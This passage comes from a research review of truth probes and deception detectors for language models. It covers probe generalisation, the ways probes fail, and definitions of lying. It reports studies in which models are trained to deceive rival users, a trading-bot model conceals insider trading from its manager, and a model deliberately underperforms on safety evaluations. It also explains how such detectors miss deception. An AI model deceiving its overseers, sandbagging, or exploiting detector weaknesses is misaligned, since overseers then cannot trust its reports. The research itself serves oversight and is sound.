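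A detector built on one model also worked when that model processed replies written by another. Its AUROC usually came within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on the first model's own replies. At least some signs of error can therefore be detected without access to the internal states of the model that made the mistake.

### Errors that a model repeats every time

*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) reports a more direct test of errors that a model repeats when asked again. Three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters answered questions about company filings, such as how much a figure had changed between two years. Each prompt included the part of the filing that contained the necessary facts. Wang asked each question eight more times and called an answer confident if all eight new answers matched it. Between 15% and 23% of the confident answers were wrong.

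Wang compared linear probes with signals from the model's output, including token probabilities and the model's own judgment of whether its answer was true. These are the AUROCs for confident answers only.

| Model | Best output signal | Probe on the prompt, before the answer | Probe averaged over the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
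| Gemma 2 9B | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

The model's assessment of its own answer barely separated correct from wrong answers here, and the probes did clearly better. Their scores still correlated with correctness, at 0.23 to 0.38, after Wang removed the linear effect of every confidence measure. Those measures included the self-assessment, which matters because repeating an answer is not quite the same as endorsing it. This remaining correlation is hard to explain if the probes measure only endorsement.

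The probes' advantage was greatest when the model had read the right numbers but combined them wrongly, or got the sign wrong. The probes scored 0.70 to 0.81 on these errors, while a combination of all the output signals scored 0.47 to 0.61.

However, these results should be compared with a baseline above 0.5. In a pilot with 800 questions, Wang trained the same kind of probe on a copy of Qwen3 8B with random weights, and it reached 0.63. An untrained network still passes on surface features of the text, and some of those features predict errors. The middle column of the table also shows that most of the advantage was present before the model began its answer, so the probes were mainly detecting the kinds of question the model tends to get wrong.

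Other studies show that the benefit of using a probe depends on which answers researchers test. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tested the half of each dataset on which a model was most confident. On TruthfulQA, the models got 39% of those items wrong, and probes beat the model's own confidence by a median of 0.18 or 0.30 AUROC, depending on the type of probe. By contrast, *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that simple measures of output confidence detected hallucinations better than probes did in every model it tested with more than 410 million parameters. Output confidence can work well when the model is visibly uncertain about many of the answers it gets wrong, but by definition it is little help in detecting confident errors.

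*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) inserted errors into models' step-by-step reasoning. A linear probe detected the errors with an AUROC above 0.98, but its score did not predict whether an error would make the final answer wrong.

### How much of the signal is specific to the model?

If a probe mostly recognises hard questions, a probe trained on another model's activations should predict errors almost as well. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. Each probe predicted whether a target model would answer correctly, using either the target's own activations or those of a different model that had read the same question. All the activations came from the last token of the question, before any answer existed.

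On the full test sets, the target's own activations gave no consistent advantage. The other models' activations predicted the target's success just as well in mathematics, and did so for two of the three targets in factual recall. The exception was Gemma, but its activations were also usually the best for predicting the other models' success, so they may simply represent questions better.

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between models was making a difference hard to detect. Pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. Suppose that models A and B each answer half of 100 questions correctly, and are both right or both wrong on 80. A probe that predicted B's success perfectly, and contained no other information about A, would have an AUROC of 0.80 for A's success. On the 20 questions that only one model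 answers correctly, its AUROC for A would be 0.

The researchers therefore tested the probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. They did not retrain the probes on those questions, because a probe could then have learned to predict the other model's success and reverse the answer. The table shows how much higher the AUROC was with the target model's own activations than with the best alternative from another model, averaged over layers. It comes from an extended comparison that added a larger model, Qwen 3 32B.

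| Target model | Trivia, all questions | Trivia, disagreements | MATH problems, disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.018 | +0.034 | −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.000 | +0.018 | −0.011 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.010 | +0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen 3 32B | −0.010 | +0.022 | −0.009 |

With the original three models, the advantage on disagreements was statistically significant for every target on every factual dataset. With the larger model included, it held for all four targets on two of the factual datasets but was weaker on the third. The advantage did not appear in mathematics.

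Ashuach and colleagues describe the factual advantage as about 5%. This is the share of the remaining distance to a perfect score that a model's own activations close:

$$\frac{\text{AUROC}_{\text{own}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{other}}}{1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{other}}}.$$

For Gemma on trivia, the gain of 0.034 closes 6.8% of the distance to a perfect score. The best alternative therefore scored about 0.50, and the probe on Gemma's own activations scored about 0.53, only slightly above chance. At the best single layer, the gain was 0.081.

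The test may also exaggerate the advantage. As the example with A and B shows, when the two models disagree, any information in B's activations about B's own success misleads the probe that reads them. Some of the gap could therefore come from this misleading signal rather than from useful information in A's activations. Either explanation requires activations to contain something specific to one model, but the full test sets are a better guide to how much that information helps in ordinary use.

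In factual recall, the advantage was close to zero in the early layers, became reliable from around layer 10 to 15, and then grew. This pattern suggests that the advantage reflects whether a particular model has retrieved a particular fact. For example, two models may both represent that a question concerns an obscure film when only one has stored the director's name.

Most of the signal is public, meaning that anyone who sees the question could in principle use it. Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its names and nouns and gave the model the words "This text discusses" followed by that list. Probes on those activations recovered between 54% and 75% of the original above-chance performance on the factual datasets, and 76% on MATH, where a word such as "eigenvalue" suggests a difficult problem. On GSM1K, a set of school arithmetic problems, performance fell to chance because the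 difficulty depends on the structure of the calculation rather than on words like "savings account".

The text of an answer can also help predict whether it is correct. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) found that a hidden-state probe on models' reasoning predicted whether the result was correct with an AUROC of 0.81, but a baseline that used only the text reached 0.77 to 0.78.

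A public signal can still expose errors that a model endorses. A model may be sure of its answer to a type of question it often gets wrong, and a probe trained on answers checked for correctness can flag the risk. But this warning concerns the type of question, and a second model could supply it. Ashuach and colleagues' probes did not have the answer as input, so they would give the same score to a right and a wrong answer to the same question. Their results therefore do not explain how Orgad and colleagues' probe chose between such answers, which requires information that appears as the model writes.

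### Removing clues in the answer

Probes can also pick up superficial clues in the answers. For example, if a model's wrong answers tend to be longer, a probe can do well by measuring length. In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent this by changing the labels. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to predict whether the added word was accurate.

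| Answer | Added word | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | True | accurate |
| Correct | False | inaccurate |
| Wrong | True | inaccurate |
| Wrong | False | accurate |

With equal numbers in each class, neither the answer nor the added word predicts the label by itself. An accurate word follows a long answer exactly half the time. The probe therefore has to combine the added word with information about the answer.

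Bhandari and colleagues trained small neural networks as four-class probes on trivia questions. They then tested them, without further training, on short factual questions from HaluEval, a hallucination benchmark, and PopQA, which asks about obscure subjects. For comparison, they used ordinary probes trained to predict correctness from the last token of the answer. Each cell gives the AUROC for the four-class probe, then for the ordinary probe.

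| Model | Trivia (training set's own type) | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.76 / 0.77 | 0.74 / 0.65 | 0.65 / 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.69 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.69 | 0.68 / 0.64 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.73 / 0.62 | 0.68 / 0.61 | 0.57 / 0.59 |

The four-class probes did better in five of the six transfer tests, even though the ordinary probes did better on trivia for two of the three models. This would fit with ordinary probes relying on clues specific to the trivia dataset. But the two kinds of probe also read different tokens, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. On PopQA, up to 22% of a model's replies were requests for clarification, which were labeled as wrong.

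The design does not fully rule out superficial clues either. Suppose that 70% of long answers are wrong and 70% of short ones are correct. A probe could then predict "accurate" whenever a long answer is followed by "False" or a short one by "True", and it would be right 70% of the time. A linear probe cannot build this rule from separate signals for length and for the added word, but a neural network can. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge that their networks may be doing something like this. Their best linear probes also performed above chance on all three datasets, although usually less well than the networks. For those linear probes to work, the model itself must have at least partly combined information about the answer with the added word.

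Even a perfect version of this design would not show whether a probe catches errors that the model endorses. If a model endorses its answer, "True" fits its own judgement and "False" does not. A probe that detected only whether the label fits the model's judgement could score above chance and transfer between datasets, because that judgement usually correlates with correctness. Bhandari and colleagues did not ask the models to judge their answers, so their transfer results cannot distinguish such a probe from one that catches endorsed errors. Testing the same probes only on endorsed answers, or on conflict cases like Lu's, would distinguish the two.

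## Why do truth probes fail when the wording, task or instructions change?

A truth probe may rank new statements well when they resemble its training data, but fail when a statement contains the word "not" or requires counting, or when the prompt mentions somebody's opinion. The cause can be the probe's training data, the model's processing or the nature of truth, and the remedy depends on the cause.

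| Why the probe fails | How researchers can tell | What can help |
|---|---|---|
| Truth coincides with something else throughout the training data | One probe trained on old and new cases together succeeds | Training examples in which the two differ |
| The model has not worked out the answer where the probe reads | Even probes trained on the new cases do badly | Another layer or token, more reasoning, a stronger model |
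| Nobody can label the cases that matter | The test set contains only settled questions | Waiting for answers, or finding new ways to check them |
| The activations are the same whether the statement is true or false | Twin cases exist | Evidence from outside the model |

Better training data directly fixes only the coincidences in the top row. To diagnose such a coincidence, a researcher has to train a single probe on both kinds of case. In the earlier example of four sentences about Paris, separate probes could classify the affirmative and negated sentences perfectly by using the association number in opposite ways, but no single linear probe could classify both kinds from that number alone.

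### Two failures from 2023

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment with Meta's LLaMA 30B. Their neural-network probes, trained on other topics, classified scientific facts with 81% to 83% accuracy, depending on the layer. They then negated some of the facts, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", and accuracy fell to between 37% and 41%. A probe that mostly ignored the negation would perform this poorly, because it would score a false negated statement as highly as the true statement it negates. Adding the affirmative facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to between 53% and 60%.

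Later work has largely fixed this failure. As in the Paris example, training on both kinds of statement helps. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) trained new neural-network probes on negated statements. On Llama 3.1 8B, these did about as well as probes for the original statements.

The choice of layer also matters. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found transfer from affirmative to negated statements in middle layers but not in early ones. For the same model, the AUROC on negated statements was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10. At layer 7, the direction that depends on polarity accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and the general truth direction for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the general direction dominated. Levinstein and Herrmann probed late layers, so a poor choice of layer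 does not obviously explain their result. The age of their model might explain it, since Bao and colleagues found that transfer to negated statements was more consistent in more capable models.

The other early failure concerns methods that use no labels. Contrast-consistent search looks for a direction that gives opposite answers to a question probabilities adding up to 1. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can satisfy this requirement. Take a feature $h$ that is 1 if a question has an even number of words and 0 otherwise, and let the probe give $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$. The loss for each question is then

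$$\big[h - (1 - (1 - h))\big]^2 + \min\{h,\, 1-h\}^2 = 0,$$

which is the best possible value, although the probe only counts words.

The theorem leaves open whether a real probe could compute such a feature from activations, and whether training would find it. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews and gave them to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The unsupervised methods had been good at telling positive reviews from negative ones, but with the added words their accuracy fell to 50%, and they often sorted the prompts by the added word instead. When the prompts included a randomly chosen opinion from a character called Alice, the methods predicted her opinion instead of the review's tone. In a subtler version, the researchers wrote in the prompt that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because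 she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the probes trained with contrast-consistent search then predicted Alice's wrong answers about companies and the correct answers about everything else.

Levinstein and Herrmann found a similar problem with the method. At the last layer of LLaMA 30B, their probe gave affirmative statements an average score of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, so it had learned to detect negation.

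Training on labels fixes these failures, because a random word does not predict the labels. Logistic regression trained on labels worked well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. But researchers wanted unsupervised methods for questions that nobody can label, where the problem remains. Farquhar and colleagues expect it to affect future methods too, even those with stricter consistency requirements, because language models also represent other people's beliefs, which can be just as consistent.

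### When truth and the expected answer always coincide

Labels do not help if truth and some other property agree on every labelled example. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) demonstrates this with a game. The system prompt tells the model a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model is supposed to tell an ally the true value and a rival the opposite. It replies with a letter whose meaning changes from trial to trial, so a probe cannot succeed just by predicting the letter.

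| User | Secret bit | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a researcher trains a probe only on conversations with allies, where the model should be honest. The labels for truth and for the expected answer are then identical, so training on either gives the same probe, and the training data give no reason to call it a truth probe rather than an expected-answer probe. In conversations with rivals, the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUROCs for truth and for the expected answer must add up to 1, as they do on Lu's conflict cases.

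Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards for playing the game well until it answered every rival falsely. At the final layer, the probe trained on ally trials had an average AUROC for truth of 0.006 on rival trials, across three training runs. A probe trained on both ally and rival trials, with the secret bit as the label, scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low score doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it.

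The mixed probe's score of 1.000 on rivals is only slightly better than the 0.994 that the first probe would get with its sign reversed. But the reversed probe would be wrong about allies, whereas the mixed probe's training labels were correct for both. In four of the reward-trained models, the cosine similarity between the two probes' directions was between 0.53 and 0.59, whereas reversing the first probe would give −1. The mixed probe also cannot be working out the bit from the expected answer and the user's role, because the bit matches the expected answer for allies and contradicts it for rivals, and no weighted sum of answer and role follows that rule. The activations must therefore contain further information about the bit. However, the evidence that one probe works for both kinds of user is incomplete, because Jayabahu did not keep the mixed probe's results on held-out ally trials.

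Like the negation failure, this one can be fixed by adding training examples in which the two candidate properties differ. The fix requires labelled examples of the model deceiving a rival, which developers may not have if they have not yet caught the model lying. The comparison also does not show how much of the gain came from separating the labels, because the mixed probe had twice as many training examples (about 700, versus about 350 for the other).

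The most important limitation, according to Jayabahu, is that the prompt states the secret bit, so the probe may only be reading a copy of the prompt. In a harder version, the model has to infer the bit. For example, the prompt might give the lengths of two queues and say that the bit is 1 if queue P is shorter than queue Q. On a Gemma 2 9B model instructed to deceive rivals, the mixed probe could read a stated bit by layer 4, but when the bit had to be inferred, the probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and rose to 1.000 in later layers. That delay is evidence against simple copying. However, none of the models deceived rivals reliably in the harder version, so it does not reproduce the main result.

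Even in the harder version, the bit can be determined from the prompt alone. If the system prompt misstated the real access flag, the activations would be the same as if it were correct, and no mix of allies and rivals in the training data would help a probe tell the two cases apart.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Ying and colleagues tested transfer across a wider range of statements. On Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one of their five domains (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) generalised well to the other four. The same probes failed almost completely on two other datasets, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

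One dataset covers sycophancy, or changing an answer to agree with the user. The researchers asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked them again with a user who claimed relevant expertise and favoured a particular answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. In the other dataset, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest. The user then expects false statements, so the researchers counted true statements as lies and false ones as honest.

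A probe trained on all the domains together did about as well on each as a probe trained on that domain alone. So one direction works across all the domains, but training on a single domain fails to find it. Ying and colleagues explain this by proposing that there is a mixture of directions, some useful in every domain and others in only one. After they removed the most general directions from the activations, probes trained on a single domain were still accurate there but scored close to chance on the others.

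The joint probe is a better lie detector but not a better truth probe. In the dishonesty dataset, a perfect detector of literal truth would have an AUROC of 0, because every true statement counts as a lie. To succeed both there and on ordinary facts, a probe has to favour false statements in the dishonesty dataset and true ones elsewhere. The sycophancy labels record whether the model departed from its earlier answer, which is closer to endorsement than to truth. A user's claim to have a doctorate is also some evidence about the right answer, so the model may sometimes have changed its judgement rather than lied.

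Ying and colleagues also found a geometric measure that predicts transfer. Researchers often compare two probes by the cosine of the angle between their directions, $w_A$ and $w_B$. This treats all dimensions equally, although activations vary a lot in some and hardly at all in others. The alternative, Mahalanobis cosine similarity, weights the comparison by $\Sigma$, the covariance of the test activations:

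$$\cos_{\Sigma}(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^{T}\,\Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^{T}\,\Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^{T}\,\Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

For example, the directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they look nearly opposite. If the activations have a variance of 100 in the first dimension and 1 in the second, with no correlation between them, the weighted cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) ≈ 0.83. The two probes would rank most statements similarly, because the activations vary little in the second dimension, where the probes disagree.

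Across pairs of datasets, the weighted measure explained 98% of the variation in AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This is partly because its numerator is the covariance of the two probes' scores on the test data, which makes the measure the correlation between those scores. A probe whose scores closely follow those of a good probe for the test domain will also do well there. But computing the measure requires a probe already trained on the test domain, and therefore labels from it. The measure explains why transfer succeeds or fails between known domains, but it cannot be used to predict whether a probe will work on a new kind of lie.

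The gap between sycophancy and the other domains also depends on how developers trained the model. Probes trained on four of the five domains had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the base versions of two Llama models, which had not been trained as chatbots. In the chat versions, the AUROC was 0.62 for the larger model and 0.59 for the smaller. A probe's training set may therefore stop being adequate when developers release a new version of the model.

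### When the model has not worked out the answer

Besides negating statements, Haller and colleagues added typos and stray punctuation, reordered sentences to sound like Yoda, and translated statements into French and Spanish. They trained and tested new probes on each version, more than 2,000 in total across ten models. AUROC generally fell as the text became more unusual, measured by perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts the text less accurately. Translation lowered AUROC sharply without raising perplexity. Each probe was trained and tested on statements altered in the same way, so a mismatch between training and test statements cannot explain the decline. Haller and colleagues conclude that models represent truth reliably only when statements resemble the models' training text.

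Some of the decline may have other causes, such as typos that turn one name into another or machine translations that change whether a statement is true. Neural-network probes declined most steeply on the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B. But when the researchers asked the models whether each statement was true, the changes affected the larger models slightly less. The 70B model may therefore have kept information that the probes could not extract, perhaps because its internal states have many more dimensions but its probes were trained on a similar number of statements.

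A misspelt statement usually still contains enough information to identify the claim. So when a probe fails on one, the model has probably not connected the unusual wording with the relevant information it learned in training, at least not in a form the probe can read. Training the probe on more misspelt text would help only if its current training set is too small; otherwise, the model itself has to improve.

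*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found a similar problem with statements that take several steps to check, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A capable model can recall where each city is, but it also has to count. On Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on this task reached an AUROC of 0.82, while one trained on lists of two cities reached only 0.57 on the longer lists. Models can judge a list of two by checking each city separately, without counting. Better training data could therefore raise the AUROC from 0.57 to 0.82, but the remaining errors need another explanation. For example, the model may not have finished counting by the end of the sentence.

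Arithmetic gave similar results. Probes worked well for a single operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, but worse for two and worse still for three. Even a probe trained on two operations scored below 0.65 on three. Arithmetic truths have no twin cases, so the outside world can't explain these failures. The four models had between 2 and 9 billion parameters. The probes read only the last token of the prompt, before the model could write out any working, and letting it do so might have helped.

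### Context and instructions

A truth probe should respond to relevant information in the prompt and ignore everything else. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested this with school science questions, such as whether New York has its shortest days in December or June. The researchers placed premises before each answer, for example that New York is in the northern hemisphere. A logistic regression probe on Llama 2 7B, trained without premises, gave answers an average probability of 0.50 when they appeared alone. This rose to 0.78 after premises that supported the answer and fell to 0.24 after premises that contradicted it.

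Irrelevant text moved the probability about as far as relevant text did. On average, the ratio was 0.90 for an unrelated premise and 1.04 for a string of random characters. Training with premises present lowered these ratios to 0.58 and 0.52, which seems to repair part of the failure. Much of the improvement may come from a stronger response to relevant text, since the effect of a supporting premise grew from 0.28 to 0.42. Multiplying that effect by the ratio for unrelated premises gives them a rough effect of 0.25 before the change in training and 0.24 after, so the response to irrelevant text may have changed little.

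Schouten and colleagues also used statements about pictures that the model could not see. The prompt might describe a picture as showing four children playing in water, then claim that the children are wet. A probe can learn whether the claim follows from the description. No amount of training on descriptions could teach it whether the children really are wet, because the description might not match the picture.

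Instructions can change a probe's output without adding any information about the statement. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* compared plain statements with the same statements preceded by the question "Is the following correct?" For simple facts, the truth directions in the two formats were almost perpendicular. The angle alone is weak evidence of a real difference, because ordinary cosine similarity predicted transfer poorly in Ying and colleagues' work. But probes trained on plain statements also had sharply lower AUROC at some layers when tested on statements with the question.

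Asking the question also helped probes trained on two-step arithmetic transfer to simple facts. They transferred poorly without it, but reached an average AUROC of 0.96 with it or a similar instruction. Probes trained with differently worded instructions also had very similar directions. So this failure looks fixable, either by training on several formats or by using the same instruction every time.

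Training a new probe for every prompt can also create an apparent failure. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B 14 instructions to deceive rivals and trained a new probe on ally trials for each one. The probes' AUROCs for truth on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some prompts had reversed the model's representation of truth. A single fixed probe, trained under another prompt, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same trials, so most of the apparent difference between prompts came from differences between the probes. Under one prompt, the new probe and the fixed one were both perfect on held-out ally trials but scored 0.080 and 0.986, respectively, on rival trials.

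A probe reused on a new task can score much lower than one trained on that task. When Jayabahu applied probes trained on stated bits to inferred bits, one scored only 0.282, while a probe trained on the inferred bits reached 1.000. Reporting results for both reused and newly trained probes makes it easier to tell whether the probe or the model's activations have changed.

### What should count as true?

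Some statements are neither clearly true nor clearly false, so researchers have to decide how to label them. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Representational Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, measured how much this decision affects truth probes. They first trained probes to separate true statements from everything else, including claims about fiction ("The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean") and claims built from invented names ("The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates"). They then moved one group into the "true" class and retrained the probes on the same activations.

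Across 16 models, counting the invented claims as true changed up to 40% of the probe's verdicts, with the largest effect for word definitions. Counting the fictional claims as true changed at most 8.2%. The number of relabelled statements does not explain this difference by itself, because both changes greatly enlarged the "true" class. The definitions dataset has 2,469 true statements, 3,500 invented claims and 2,448 fictional ones. Dies and colleagues attribute the difference to familiarity, since the models' training data mentions Bikini Bottom but not Norminsk.

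The models did not change during this experiment, so the new verdicts were due entirely to the labels. The right label for a claim about Norminsk depends on what the probe is for, so collecting more data cannot settle it. A hallucination monitor should probably treat invented names as errors, while a study of how models represent fiction might need a separate class for them.

Levinstein and Herrmann identify a harder problem with labels. People label statements by verifying them or by relying on experts, so even a better dataset than Marks and Tegmark's statements or TruthfulQA could not fully separate truth from what people can verify or what experts accept. To rule out both alternatives, researchers would need true statements that nobody can verify and no expert accepts, but they could not know which statements to label true.

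This limit differs from the one set by twin cases because the activations might contain the answer to a question that people have not settled. If a long argument in a model's training data implies the solution to a disputed problem, the model could represent that solution before any expert accepts it. Researchers could test for this by recording a probe's scores on open questions and waiting until someone settles them. If the scores matched the settled answers, the probe could not be following only what experts accepted when the model was trained. But the test would cover only questions that people eventually settle, and these may be easier for models too.

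## Which parts of deception can be found inside a model?

A truth probe might work as a lie detector even if it measures only endorsement. If a model's output describes a car as sound while its activations represent it as faulty, a researcher may be able to spot the mismatch without knowing anything about the car. But a model can lie without deceiving anyone, or deceive someone without lying, and only some of what distinguishes the two is inside the model.

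### Lying and deceiving

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definitions. To lie is to make a statement to another person that you believe is false, intending them to believe it. To deceive is, as before, to intentionally cause a false belief, but here the deceiver must also know or believe that it is false.

Deceiving does not require a false statement, or any statement at all. A person who wants to catch a thief can pack a bag to make the thief believe they are leaving on holiday. In another of the entry's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with him the night before. Philosophers call this kind of misleading truth a palter.

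"Deceive" is also a success verb, like "persuade". A lie that nobody believes is still a lie, but it deceives nobody.

| Condition | Needed for lying? | Needed for deceiving? | Where it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker believes its own statement is false | Yes | No | Inside the speaker |
| The speaker intends the hearer to believe something the speaker thinks false | Yes, on the traditional definition | Yes | Inside the speaker |
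| The statement is false | Disputed | No | Outside |
| The hearer comes to have a false belief as a result | No | Yes | Outside |

Philosophers also disagree about whether lying requires an intention to deceive. Some say that a frightened witness who gives false testimony is lying even if they don't expect or want anyone to believe it.

### Does a lie have to be false?

In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, Fascist guards ask a prisoner where his comrade Ramon Gris is hiding. The prisoner thinks Gris is with his cousins, but to mislead the guards he says Gris is in the cemetery. Gris happens to be there, and the guards arrest him. On the traditional definition of lying, the prisoner lied even though what he said was true.

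In *The Truth about Lying*, Turri and Turri tested whether ordinary people think a lie must be false. In their story, federal agents ask Jacob where his friend Mary is. Jacob thinks she is at her brother's house but tells them she is at the grocery store, where she really is. Asked a yes-or-no question, 78% of participants said that Jacob had lied or had not told the truth. In a second experiment, participants chose among four descriptions, and 88% said that he "tried to tell a lie but failed to tell a lie". Only 2 of 41 said he had succeeded. Turri and Turri conclude that a lie must be false, and that the yes-or-no question gave participants no way to describe a failed attempt.

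Wiegmann, Samland and Waldmann reply in *Lying despite telling the truth* that these answers fit the traditional view once we consider how people interpret such questions in conversation. They report three further experiments that support that view.

Whether a lie must be false affects what a lie detector could achieve in principle. If it need not be, whether a model lied depends only on its statement, belief and intention, all of which are available to someone with full access to the model. Otherwise, someone with that access can detect only attempts to lie. Under either definition, a developer deciding whether to trust a model would want to know whether it tried to lie.

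### A car with no faults

Suppose a dealer uses a language model as a sales assistant, and the model tells a buyer, "This car has no faults." Suppose also that an instrument records everything the model computes and reports its beliefs and intentions without error. Assume for now that the model has such states, or something that works like them.

| Case | Model's belief | The car | Buyer's prior belief | Lie? | Deceives the buyer about the car? |
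|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | Gearbox is faulty | Faulty | None | Yes | Yes |
| Different belief | No faults | Faulty | None | No | No |
| Different car | Gearbox is faulty | Sound | None | Disputed | No |
| Informed buyer | Gearbox is faulty | Faulty | Gearbox is faulty | Yes | No |
| Convinced buyer | Gearbox is faulty | Faulty | No faults | Yes | Depends on the definition |

In the starting case, the dealer's notes in the prompt record a faulty gearbox, and the buyer believes what the model says. The perfect reader reports that the model believes its own statement is false and intends to mislead.

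If a mechanic instead missed the fault and the notes describe the car as sound, the model believes what it tells the buyer. The buyer ends up with the same false belief as before, but the reader detects that the model endorses its statement and intends to inform. Some philosophers think a person can deceive by mistake. On their view, the model has deceived the buyer, but there is no sign of dishonesty for the reader to detect.

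In the next case, the model has the original notes again, but another mechanic replaced the gearbox this morning and nobody updated the notes. The buyer's new belief about the car is true, so the model has not deceived the buyer about the car. The buyer may still be wrong about whether the model believes what it said. The reader's report is the same as in the starting case.

The model's statement also stays the same when only the buyer's prior belief changes. A buyer who has privately seen an inspection report does not believe the model, so the attempt fails. A buyer who was already sure the car was sound has a false belief, but the model did not cause it, so the traditional definition doesn't count this as deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) cites a broader definition from the philosopher Leonard Dung. It covers behaviour that causes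 false beliefs or allows them to continue, and that occurs because those beliefs serve the system's goals. The model's statement could count as deception under this definition if it stopped the buyer from having the car checked.

The different car, the informed buyer and the convinced buyer are twin cases of the starting case. The informed buyer would no longer be a twin case if they wrote "I've seen the inspection report" to the model. The reader could then report the model's prediction of what the buyer believes, though that prediction might also be wrong.

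The missing information doesn't matter for many purposes. Suppose the model tries to mislead 100 of 1,000 buyers and succeeds with 60. The perfect reader flags all 100 attempts, which is enough for a dealer who wants an honest assistant. But someone estimating the harm to buyers needs to know which 60 believed the model, and how many others it misled unintentionally.

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) target strategic deception, which they define as systematically attempting to cause a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. This definition does not require the attempt to succeed.

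### Training a probe on instructions to deceive

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes to detect strategic deception in Llama 3.3 70B. They compared two training sets, one with contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive and one with responses to simple role-playing scenarios. They then tested the probes in more realistic settings. In one, the model plays a trading bot that acts on an insider tip, against company policy, and then conceals this from its manager. In another, it deliberately does badly on safety evaluations.

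The probe separated honest from deceptive responses with an AUROC between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of chats unrelated to deception, it caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call such probes promising but not yet good enough to be a robust defence.

*Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train a probe with contrasting instructions. The researcher supplies a statement such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth" as the model's reply to two prompts. One prompt says "Pretend you are an honest person making statements about the world", and the other says "deceptive" instead of "honest". A logistic regression then learns to predict which prompt preceded the reply, using the model's activations over the reply. It ignores the last five tokens,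 so that most of the activations it uses come from before the words reveal whether the statement is true.

The two classes contain the same replies, so the probe cannot separate them by whether a statement is true. There is also no listener, so it cannot learn whether deception succeeds. It can only learn how the instruction affects the model's internal states, which makes this a better way to look for intention than training on true and false statements. But an instruction to be deceptive may lead the model to represent several things at once, such as an intention to mislead, the kind of character it is playing, and an expectation that the sentence will end in a falsehood.

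The false-alarm rate matters as much as the AUROC. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on records of AI agents that use software tools. A probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of the deceptive runs when its threshold flagged 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it flagged 1%. Google's Gemini took the actions, but the activations came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the records. The probe therefore detected information in GLM's activations about the written record and had no access to any intention in Gemini.

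### Which instructions work?

Natarajan and colleagues applied the default pair of instructions to a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and tested the probe on ten datasets. Several came from MASK, a benchmark of whether models stay truthful when a prompt gives them a reason to lie. On MASK's "known facts" questions, which pressure a model to lie about general knowledge, the default probe's AUROC was only 0.374.

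The researchers then wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure. The table compares the default probe with the best targeted probe on five of the datasets.

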